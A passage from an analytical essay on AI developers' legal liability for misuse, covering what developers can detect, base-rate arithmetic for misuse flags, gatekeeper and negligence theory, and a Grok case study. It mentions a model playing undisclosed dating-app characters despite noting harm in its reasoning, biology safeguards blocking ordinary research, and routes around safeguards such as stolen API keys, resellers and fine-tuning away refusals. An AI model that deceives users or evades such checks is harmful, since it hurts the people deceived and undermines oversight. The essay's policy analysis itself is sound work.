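|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Traffic, but little of its content | The subscriber, though not who was using the connection | Very little, short of refusing to connect someone | Nothing already copied, though it can end the service |
| Marketplace | Listings, messages and payments, but often not the goods | The seller's account, which may carry a false name | Listings with suspicious wording, and sellers it has banned | It can remove the listing, cancel the sale and refund the buyer |
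| Developer hosting its own model | Requests and outputs, but seldom what the user does with them | The account holder, who may have a false name or a stolen account | Requests and outputs that its safeguards recognise as harmful | It can close the account but cannot recall the output |
| Deployer using a hosted model | Its users' conversations, and what they do in the rest of the product | Its own users | Harmful requests, and features that invite misuse | It can close a user's account and delete what it stores |
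| Developer of an open-weight model | Nothing, unless someone publishes or reports a misuse | Almost nobody | Only what it deals with before release | Nothing, for copies that people have already downloaded |

A developer that hosts its model can see more of the preparation for a wrong than eBay could. eBay could seldom tell from a listing whether a bracelet was genuine, whereas a fraudster's request and the resulting email both pass through the developer's computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of misuse of the company's Claude models. According to the report, a social network usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but a developer may notice it while the operators are still planning it. The developer can't see what happens to the material afterwards, and Anthropic relied on public reporting and other companies'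 data to find out. A marketplace sees more of the sale, including the buyer's complaint.

When a deployer stands between the developer and the public, the developer sees less of how its model is used. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three in four of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going. The studio's instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in any conversation. In a few of the sampled conversations, the model's reasoning contained references to the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

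The studio was the wrongdoer, but an honest deployer is often the company best placed to notice a dishonest user, because it knows what its product is for. A request for malware is odd in a bank's customer service chat, but it may look routine among the millions of coding requests that reach the developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act divides duties between the companies that provide models, those that provide systems and those that deploy them, and argues that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows.

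### How developers find misuse

Developers find some misuse with software that monitors conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", which are versions of Claude that each look for one type of violation while the main conversation continues. The company also compares the images people upload with a database of known child abuse images. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American centre that collects them, of which 12,614 came from these matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images (Anthropic, 2026). Matching is the part of this work most like a marketplace's, because it detects copies of material already known to be illegal. It is little help against a new fraudulent email written by the model.

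Developers also get leads from outsiders. Anthropic uncovered a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Like Tiffany's complaints to eBay, these tips alerted the companies to misuse, but they came from organisations with their own investigators, which few victims have.

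Some wrongdoers reveal their plans to the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, including one on how to stop Facebook from detecting their fake accounts. A counterfeiter has no reason to send eBay anything similar. When users reveal a plan to the model, investigators can look for its results outside the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company found online activity that matched tactics one user had described.

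The number of misusers that developers have caught depends on what one counts. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had closed for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. They included only accounts that investigators knew enough about to study. In total, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of 2025.

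This rise of more than sixteenfold is a poor measure of misuse, because the company also closes accounts for other reasons, such as use from a country where it offers no service, and one operator can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly switched to a second set when Anthropic closed them.

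### What they miss

A wrongdoer can hide by using somebody else's account. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the cost to a customer. The campaign ran for a month, and its activity appeared under the names of the customers who owned the keys. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list and set up a site where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement.

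Many people can also use a single account. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A developer that closes such an account cuts off all of the reseller's customers who use it, but may not learn any of their names.

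In other cases the developer has agreed not to keep the evidence. Some services offer access to Claude with zero data retention, so nobody stores the conversations. A platform for virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service used one of these services to hide its users' requests. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made chikungunya, a painful disease spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible. Anthropic does not claim the scientists meant harm, but it closed the accounts. The operator returned within days, and the platform's developers then had it send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

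That last step is a common problem for developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that wrongdoers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each developer sees only part of it. Even when a developer finds an operation, it may not learn who is responsible. The two groups that OpenAI described in June reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and OpenAI could not establish which institution one of the groups worked for. This matters because a victim needs a name to sue the direct wrongdoer.

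Developers published all these cases and chose which ones to include. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable, not typical. The published cases are good evidence of how misusers hide, but they can't show what share of misuse developers catch.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts and people misuse 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 misused accounts, misses 100, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent accounts. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

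The detector in this example is fairly accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because innocent users outnumber misusers 999 to 1. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 47% of the flags would be right. The problem is worse for the rarest and most dangerous kinds of misuse. If only 10 of the million accounts belonged to people trying to make a biological weapon, the original detector would flag 9 of them, along with about 10,000 innocent users.

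Developers publish some figures on how often their safeguards interrupt people. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, passes risky-looking requests to a less capable model, a step the company calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Fallbacks therefore interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, and most were probably false alarms, since few users want to make weapons or malware. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 5% of innocent accounts, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

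Biologists fared much worse. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought a single misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5.1's safeguards gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic expected them to trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5.

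Appeals against account closures provide another rough measure of error. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 closures, or about 11% of the number of appeals. The error rate among the millions who did not appeal could be higher or lower, because innocent people may not bother to appeal and fraudsters with spare accounts have little reason to.

Detection rates are harder to find, because a developer would have to know how much misuse it had missed. Developers instead test their models on attacks they have prepared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refused prompts designed to get round its training. Half of the prompts were written by an attacking model that had not been used in that training. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards that protect the public service. The results show whether one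 model resists known kinds of attack better than another, but they don't measure how many real fraudsters get through.

It is therefore doubtful that a flag gives a developer knowledge of a misuse. A flagged account in the example has about a one in twelve chance of being misused, which is reason to look at the account but not to conclude that it is being misused. At least 30% of the Tiffany jewellery on eBay was counterfeit, so a Tiffany listing picked at random was more likely to be fake than the flagged account is to be misused. eBay still lacked the specific knowledge that the court required.

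A flag points to one account, though, and the developer can often find out more by reading the conversation. Checking all 10,890 flags at ten minutes each would take 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one employee, which a large developer can afford. It would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know about a fraudster whose account had been at the top of an unread list for six months. A company with four employees and the same number of flags has a better excuse.

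The developer can also respond mildly to a weak flag. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A wrongly flagged user then loses a few answers instead of the whole account, much as a Fable 5 user gets an answer from a weaker model.

### When the conversation does not settle it

Reading the conversation works well for the man who uploaded the nurse's photograph, because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a fake nude of a colleague. It works badly for dual-use requests, where the same help can serve defence or attack. A security tester hired by a hospital and a criminal trying to extort money from it may both ask how to get from one of its computers to the next.

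Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and fixing known bugs is benign. The other two categories are low-risk uses, such as listing the systems that a company exposes to the internet, and high-risk uses, such as breaking into a network to test it. Whether a high-risk use is lawful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the wording of the request can't establish either. This problem is harder than the one eBay had with jewellery, because an expert could at least examine a bracelet and say whether it was genuine.

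Fable 5's safeguards aim to block these high-risk requests until Anthropic has better ways to restrict them to people it trusts. They also block many low-risk requests as a margin of safety. For some of its models, the company sends such work through a verification programme for security professionals, as Guru and colleagues explain. The programme checks the person rather than the request, as a marketplace does when it checks a seller's identity before allowing any listings. This is harder on people who have no employer to vouch for them, such as students or people who find security flaws as a hobby.

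Biology raises the same difficulty. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and said the aim was to find new painkillers. The atlas also contained starting points for paralysing substances. The classifier let nearly all of this through, as Anthropic had intended, because it was meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that the only safe course is to reserve the most advanced biological help for approved users.

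A harmful project can also consist of individually innocent requests. One person used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers, in breach of European trade controls. The user asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic described as seeming "individually mundane". However, the user's briefings for a director described the whole effort as a way round the controls. Guru and colleagues similarly found that the most dangerous hackers often look ordinary. The operator of a 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users did. Unlike them, this operator had set up the model to carry out one step after another with little human help.

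To recognise such a pattern, a developer has to connect messages that may be days or weeks apart. OpenAI's system for this, called safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations. Such a system needs records, and thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 came with a 30-day data retention requirement.

Monitoring chats for misuse intrudes considerably on privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and in the example above the developer would have to monitor a million accounts to find 900 misusers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that holding developers responsible for what others do with their models may encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if developers have to store chat logs for long periods. A developer can limit the intrusion by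 using software to search the chats, having employees read only what it flags, and deleting everything else after a month. But the developer could then miss a fraud or a weapons project that takes longer than a month, because the early messages would be gone.

### Open-weight models after release

A developer cannot monitor the use of its model once people run it on their own computers. Their requests never reach the developer, so it has no logs of them. It also cannot close an account or repair a weakness in the copies people already have. Developers' misuse reports therefore leave out an unknown amount of misuse. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves.

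The safeguards inside the model do not last long either. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can remove a model's refusals at relatively low cost and leave its abilities largely intact, according to research reviewed by Williams and colleagues. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident. People who modify a model can also make it more capable. In one study, most of the techniques examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

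The developer's opportunity to prevent misuse therefore comes before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who modifies the model has less to uncover. It can test the model as a wrongdoer would use it, with the refusals removed and extra tools added, and leave a safety margin for techniques not yet invented. It can also offer the model as a hosted service and study how people misuse it before publishing the weights. Licence terms that forbid certain changes are easy to add, but they will not stop anyone who intends to commit a crime.

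Hosted models give the public some protection even if open-weight models have none, but only while the hosted models are more capable. A criminal whom a hosted model refuses today may only have to wait until an open-weight model can give similar help, with no one monitoring its use. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that hosted models have found.

Someone who alters an open-weight model could take over part of the responsibility for it. Williams and colleagues suggest applying duties to a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that new precautions dealt with it. The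 original developer would remain accountable for considering, before release, how others might alter its model.

This division seems fair, because a person who trains a model to produce fake nudes knows its purpose, while the original developer may never hear of it. But removing refusals is inexpensive and predictable, so a developer can hardly be surprised when it happens. Enforcement would also be difficult. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reportedly hosts over 900,000 of them, many of which appear to be modified versions of others, and the modifiers who worry regulators most are the least likely to register.

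People who modify a model are easier to find when they offer the altered version to the public. Most people who want a fake nude don't know how to run an image model at home, so they go to a website that runs one for them. The website's operator receives each photograph and request, usually takes payment, and can refuse requests. The operator therefore knows about as much about its users as the developer of a hosted model does, even though the company that trained the original model receives none of this information.

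## What each rule would lead developers to do

A developer that can detect misuse may still decide not to, because detection costs money and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Economists compare liability rules by asking what a company would do under each one if it cared only about its own costs. Real developers also care about their reputations, so these comparisons show only how much each rule adds to the pressure to detect misuse.

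### When one party should police another

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit a wrong but might have prevented it, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. Boatright (2007) lists Kraakman's conditions for such liability: punishing wrongdoers directly must be ineffective, the market must give these gatekeepers too little reason to act, and legal rules must be able to make them deter wrongs reliably at low cost.

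Police rarely catch a fraudster who works from abroad, so direct punishment does little to deter him. The developer has only a weak financial reason to stop him, since he is a paying customer. It is less certain that the developer can deter him reliably and without much harm to lawful users, since he may be able to switch to another model and some refusals harm those users a lot.

In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang interprets the condition about incentives differently, as a preference for gatekeepers who already have their own reasons to act, because the state then spends less on disciplining them. Both readings make sense, since a developer with some incentive to act costs the state less to supervise, but one with enough incentive needs no liability.

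Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, applied similar reasoning to internet providers whose subscribers spread viruses. They begin with a case where liability for someone else's wrong is unnecessary. If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, he and the retailer he works for will agree on sensible precautions, such as inspecting the van each morning, whichever of them is liable. If he has no money, the retailer will prefer to leave the liability with him, because victims can't collect more than he has. Virus writers are hard to trace and can cause billions of dollars in damage, so leaving liability with them achieves little.

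Lichtman and Posner then give two reasons for making someone else pay. One is control, meaning that that party is well placed to detect or deter the wrong. The other is what economists call the activity level. Making a retailer pay for delivery accidents raises the price of deliveries, so fewer vans are on the road, even if the retailer can do nothing more to prevent accidents. Neither reason is sufficient. A telephone company could detect crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably outweigh the benefit.

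For internet providers, they rely mainly on control. They doubt that the activity level alone would justify liability, because a new subscriber may spread a virus but may also buy things online or contribute to free software. A rule that makes the provider pay for the harm without rewarding it for these benefits will keep too many people offline. The same doubt applies to AI models, which have many lawful uses that benefit people other than the subscriber.

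Others are more sceptical of the whole approach. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) stresses that gatekeeper liability only supplements the liability of the wrongdoers, and that it is hard to show that this addition deters wrongs more cheaply than the alternatives. A 2012 reply to Lichtman and Posner on the Technology Liberation Front blog argues that internet providers had already developed informal rules for dealing with malware. AI developers also act without a court order, for example by exchanging tips with other companies. An assessment of a legal rule should therefore count only the precautions that developers would not take without it.

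### Hua and Spier's model

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) mathematically models a platform that connects firms with users. Some firms are harmful and others are safe, and the platform can pay to detect and block the harmful ones. It charges every firm the same price per interaction. In the basic version, users cannot refuse an interaction. In the AI case, the developer corresponds to the platform, its customers to the firms, and the people whom those customers might wrong to the users.

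If harmful customers can pay for all the harm they cause, the developer does not need to be liable, because the prospect of paying keeps them away. If they cannot pay and the developer is not liable, the developer accepts their money and blocks nobody. Liability leads the developer to raise its price or look for harmful customers to block.

A higher price helps only if it drives away the harmful customers first. Suppose a fraudster gains $60 from each interaction and a lawful customer gains $50. The fraudster has an 80% chance of causing $100 of harm, and the lawful customer has a 10% chance. The fraudster's expected harm of $80 exceeds his gain, so society would be better off without him. Without liability, however, he will pay more for access than the lawful customer will.

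This reverses if courts can make each customer pay enough of the damages. The threshold is the difference in gains divided by the difference in the chances of harm: $10 ÷ 0.7, or about $14. If customers must pay more than $14 of each $100 of harm, the fraudster values access less than the lawful customer does, and a price rise drives him away. Below that amount, the developer has to find and block him. Most misusers probably fall below the threshold because they are anonymous or poor, and someone using a stolen account pays nothing.

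In the model, when the fraudster pays no damages, the developer's ideal liability is $87.50 rather than the full $100. The developer charges $50, the most a lawful customer will pay, so the fraudster keeps a profit of $10 on each interaction. Hua and Spier count this profit as a benefit to society, but the developer ignores it, so under full liability it would spend too much on blocking him. Their formula corrects for this by reducing the developer's liability by $12.50, since 80% of $12.50 is $10.

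Few people would accept a fraudster's profit as a reason to tolerate fraud. If we don't count that profit, the developer should pay the full $100. In a related paper, *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier support making a manufacturer pay whatever its customers cannot, at least when those customers are similar. They warn that the rule can distort sales or safety when customers differ, for example in wealth.

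Hua and Spier find a weaker case for liability when the platform is a retail marketplace. Shoppers who expect fakes will pay less, which reduces what the marketplace can charge sellers and gives it a reason to remove those who sell fakes. This incentive works fully only if shoppers bear all the harm and can see how much effort the marketplace puts into removing them. The nurse did not buy anything, so she is in the position of the users in the basic version, for whom liability is more useful. Tiffany was not a shopper on eBay either. Hua and Spier mention that a sale can harm intellectual property owners who took no part in it, so the economic difference between counterfeits and AI misuse is smaller than it first appears.

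### The rules applied to $50 million of misuse

Suppose misuse of one developer's hosted model causes $50 million of harm a year. Safeguard A, a filter for common abuses, costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm. Safeguard B, a team that reviews many more accounts, costs another $15 million and prevents a further $5 million. These costs include the inconvenience to lawful users. Society should want A, which prevents $20 million more harm than it costs, but not B, which costs $10 million more than the harm it prevents.

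The table shows what a developer would do if it ignored its reputation, courts made no mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing. It assumes that acting on complaints costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm.

| Rule | What the developer does | Developer pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Knowledge | Closes accounts after complaints | $1 million | $46 million | $47 million |
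| Control and profit, where both exist | Adopts A and pays victims | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Negligence | Adopts A | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Strict liability | Adopts A and pays victims | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

Under an intent rule, the developer gains nothing by spending money on either safeguard. A knowledge rule makes it act on complaints, but also gives it a reason not to look for misuse. Suppose a $3 million search would find accounts responsible for $12 million of harm, and the developer could close them in time to prevent $11 million of it. The other $1 million of harm would occur after an employee had confirmed the misuse but before the developer closed the accounts. Society would gain $8 million from the search. The developer would lose $4 million, because it would pay $3 million for the search and $1 million in liability that it would have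 avoided by not looking.

Hua and Spier cite research that found the same problem in Europe, where a knowledge rule gave hosts "perverse incentives" not to monitor. The doctrine of wilful blindness probably does not apply to a developer that never builds a search tool.

Under a rule based on control and profit, the developer would adopt A unless escaping the rule cost less. Complying costs $30 million a year. If charging a flat fee instead of by the token removed the developer's direct financial interest and lost it $12 million in revenue, it would switch to the flat fee and drop the filter, and harm would return to $50 million. Lichtman and Posner describe taxi firms that put each cab into a separate company to limit their liability, and argue that courts should be sceptical of anyone who has chosen to be unable to detect or deter wrongs.

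Negligence and strict liability both lead the developer to adopt safeguard A. Under negligence, a developer that carelessly left out A would owe the $30 million in harm that A could have prevented, so it spends $10 million on A. Under strict liability, it chooses A because its total costs would be $30 million with A, compared with $50 million with no safeguards and $40 million with both. The remaining $20 million in harm falls on victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) likewise concludes that both rules create incentives to take care but allocate the risk differently.

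The developer's share of that $20 million affects which services it offers. Suppose $8 million of the harm comes from a voice-cloning feature that earns the developer $6 million in profit. The developer would withdraw the feature under strict liability, but under negligence it would keep the feature unless a court thought that offering it at all was careless.

Which result is better depends on how much lawful users, such as people who have lost their voices, gain beyond what they pay. If that gain is $5 million, the feature brings $11 million of benefits and $8 million of harm, so strict liability removes a valuable feature. If it is only $1 million, the benefits are $7 million, and negligence keeps a feature that does more harm than good.

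A safe harbour could also cause waste if its standard were too demanding. If a statute offered full protection to developers that adopted both A and B, a developer facing strict liability would accept, because $25 million is less than $30 million. It would then pay for B, which isn't worth its cost. A developer facing only negligence would refuse, since A already protects it for $10 million.

### When courts and victims make mistakes

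Real victims often don't know that a model was involved, or have suffered a loss that the law does not compensate. If they recover a quarter of their losses, safeguard A saves the developer only $7.5 million in damages and costs $10 million, so the developer will not adopt it under either negligence or strict liability. A pays for itself only if victims recover at least a third of their losses. For fraud and fake images, the law's narrow remedies may therefore matter more than the choice between these two rules.

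Huang's work on gatekeepers suggests that policing also affects what developers would do. When police catch fewer wrongdoers, they also discover fewer of the gatekeepers' failures to stop them, so gatekeepers have less reason to do that job well. Harsher sentences for the few who are caught do not fix this. If police seldom examine which model a fraudster used, its developer will rarely have to answer for helping him.

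Juries can also demand too much precaution. Suppose they would consider it careless to leave out safeguard B. If a court can identify the victims whom B would have saved, the developer owes them $5 million, which is less than B costs, so it leaves B out. If the court cannot tell these victims from the others and makes the developer pay for all the remaining $20 million in harm, the developer will buy B. Accurate evidence about causation, such as chat logs, therefore helps victims and also protects developers from having to take excessive precautions.

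A safeguard may shift some harm to another company's model instead of preventing it. If the users whom A blocks cause $25 million of the same harm elsewhere, A costs $10 million but saves society only $5 million. The developer would still adopt A, because it would no longer face claims for the harm that moved. Huang describes a similar contest between banks, each of which wants to be strict enough that money launderers go to its competitors. As a result, all the banks can spend more than is useful.

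Legal costs could change the comparison most. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that, on average, transferring a dollar to the victim of a product accident costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. At that rate, compensating victims for the remaining $20 million in losses would add more than $20 million in legal expenses, bringing the total cost of strict liability in the example above $50 million. That is no lower than the total under an intent rule, although victims would be far better off. Strict liability claims may be cheaper to litigate because nobody has to prove fault, but the parties would still dispute whether the model caused the harm. For small and numerous losses, a compensation fund or a simple claims procedure might work better than lawsuits.

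### Blocking lawful users

Critics of liability worry most about lawful users. Lichtman and Posner cite Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, among other works, for the argument that a provider will exclude risky customers too readily because it receives only part of the value of what they do. A security tester might pay $20 a month for a model that is worth $500 a month to her. If the developer wrongly blocks her, it loses $20 a month and she loses $480.

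Hua and Spier find, surprisingly, that when the platform sometimes blocks safe firms by mistake, the best level of liability stays the same or rises. Each mistake loses the platform revenue, so it puts less effort into finding harmful firms, and more liability is needed to offset this. But in the version of the model where the platform has to detect and block harmful firms, its price captures everything that a safe firm gains, so the platform loses as much from a mistake as society does. A developer that mistakenly blocks the security tester loses less than society does, so the result gives little reassurance about AI models.

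Lichtman and Posner also reply that restaurants bring their neighbours benefits they cannot charge for, but nobody proposes to stop enforcing the health code. They argue that a subsidy to keep marginal customers in the market is a better solution. A subsidy works when liability raises the price of a service, but it does not help a tester whose question the model refuses to answer at any price.

Experience with other intermediaries shows that the worry is real. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of copyright takedown requests drawn from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the sample, the material was plainly not the work the sender had complained about. More than a quarter raised clear questions about their validity. These figures measure mistaken requests, not mistaken removals,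 but some hosts told the researchers that they removed material despite doubts because they feared liability. A developer that had to act on every complaint about a user would also be tempted to act despite doubts.

In 2018 Congress created an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Within days of the Senate's vote, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section, including advertisements from people who only wanted a date. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had rarely charged anyone with the new crime, and that police had more trouble gathering evidence because advertisements had moved to sites abroad.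 Part of that move happened because the authorities had shut down the largest site, Backpage, just before the law took effect.

Craigslist reacted this way even though the new crime required intent. A rule that looks narrow to a lawyer can still deter a company from offering a service if the penalty is severe and the service earns little. AI developers might likewise withdraw free access or refuse whole subjects that few customers pay for.

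Banks offer a comparison outside the internet. Huang notes that HSBC paid an $85 million fine for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing, and that some banks have left Caribbean countries to avoid such risks. People whom banks already serve badly then lose access to accounts, which can push them further into poverty. Neither the bank nor the customers it rejects bear all the resulting harm.

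Newer data from the Digital Services Act doesn't isolate the effect of liability. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly closed accounts for a mixture of legal, commercial and ethical reasons and later reversed those closures. The figures therefore don't show how many closures a different liability rule would have prevented.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) reject the idea that liability inevitably has harmful chilling effects. They argue that judges and lawmakers have relied on outdated economics and overlooked both the money that platforms earn from bad actors and the automated tools that could stop them. They are right, but chilling effects seem most likely where a duty is vague and the company earns little from the people it excludes. A duty to block requests to undress people in photographs is clear and affects few lawful users. A general duty to prevent cybercrime would be much more likely to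 make developers refuse the security tester.

### Harms larger than the developer

The $50 million example assumes that the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined what happens when the person who causes harm cannot. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because he can lose no more than he has. He therefore takes too little care, and may engage in a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

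Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misused to cause $1 trillion of harm, for example through an engineered pandemic, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but under strict liability the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't pay more than it has. A precaution that costs $300 million would halve the chance of misuse. It would save society $500 million in expectation, so it is worth buying, but the developer would not buy it because it would save the developer only $50 million.

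Shavell found that this problem is smaller under negligence, because taking proper care removes all the liability instead of just making it less likely. In the example, the precaution would save the developer its whole expected loss of $100 million, which is still not enough to justify spending $300 million. But if the precaution cost $80 million, a developer would pay for it under negligence but not under strict liability. Supporters of strict liability for catastrophes need a way to address this, such as Weil's punitive damages for smaller incidents.

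The developer could make the problem worse by putting the model in a subsidiary with only $1 billion in assets. The subsidiary's expected loss would be $1 million, and halving the risk would be worth $500,000 to it. Courts could respond by making the parent company pay. Shavell notes that extending liability to another party reduces risk if that party has assets to lose and can control what happens.

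Compulsory insurance could also help. With full cover, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would save $500 million in premiums by spending $300 million on the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the developer has even less reason to take care than before, because it no longer risks its own assets. Insurers would find it much harder to check that a developer's safety testing was thorough than to check that a company has installed sprinklers.

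Insurers also seem unlikely to offer enough cover. Under strict liability, the developer's assets and insurance together would have to reach $600 billion before the $300 million precaution paid for itself. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Lichtman and Posner noted in 2004 that insurers avoided covering computer viruses because the losses were not independent of one another. A new way around a popular model's safeguards could likewise lead to thousands of claims at once.

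For catastrophes, liability alone probably cannot make developers take enough care. A regulator could require the $300 million precaution. Shavell warns that such rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that they do not make a company pay for the risk that remains. A developer that followed the rules might therefore still release a model too dangerous to release. Criminal penalties would give managers something to lose beyond the company's assets, but prosecutors would have to prove what the managers did wrong.

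### Small developers and open weights

A small developer can be judgment-proof even for ordinary misuse. If a start-up's model caused the same $50 million of harm but the company had only $8 million in assets, it would not spend $10 million on safeguard A under either negligence or strict liability, because bankruptcy would cost it less. Misusers would then have a good reason to choose its model over a larger competitor's.

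Legislatures could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. A start-up that makes a model for translating recipes creates little risk, but a $100 million asset requirement would keep it out of business. It would be better to base the requirement on what the model can do than on the size of the company.

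Safeguards can also favour large companies. If A costs $10 million however many customers a developer has, that is $5 per subscriber for a developer with 2 million subscribers and $100 per subscriber for one with 100,000. Small developers could share the cost by buying a filter from a specialist. Less competition would also matter to lawful users, who can now try another model when one wrongly refuses them. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability can be lower when platforms compete than when there is only one.

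The rules differ most in how they affect a developer's decision to publish its model's weights. Under a rule based on knowledge or control, publishing the weights removes most of the developer's liability, so a developer that finds it expensive to police a hosted model could avoid that expense by publishing them. Most companies would hesitate because they would lose subscription income, but a company that earns its money in other ways, such as selling computing power, would lose less.

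Strict liability has the opposite effect. Suppose that releasing the weights would disable safeguard A and return the harm to $50 million a year, but would also give researchers and small businesses $40 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Leaving aside the benefits that are the same in both cases, society would lose $10 million if the developer released the weights and $30 million if it hosted the model with safeguard A. Release would therefore be better for society, but the developer would keep the model hosted because release would raise its own costs from $30 million to $50 million.

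A negligence rule can take the $40 million into account, because a court may consider the benefits of release when it decides whether the developer acted reasonably. This would be difficult to do well, because the victims can describe exactly what they lost, while the benefits are spread among thousands of people who will not appear in court. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights after release if the harm turns out to be $200 million instead of $50 million.

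## Three kinds of misuse judged under each rule

Courts have decided little about the misuse of AI models so far, but some disputes from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to test the rules on. They concern fake sexual images, shootings and a hacking campaign. Many of the plaintiffs' claims about the companies are still unproven.

### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, works inside the social network X. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for altering pictures and video. Users found that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images of adults and children and writes that Musk's companies took weeks to get the problem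 under control.

Musk publicized the trend himself. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), he asked Grok to put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect". He also praised the growth in X's user numbers. After reports that people were making such images of children, he said those users would "suffer consequences".

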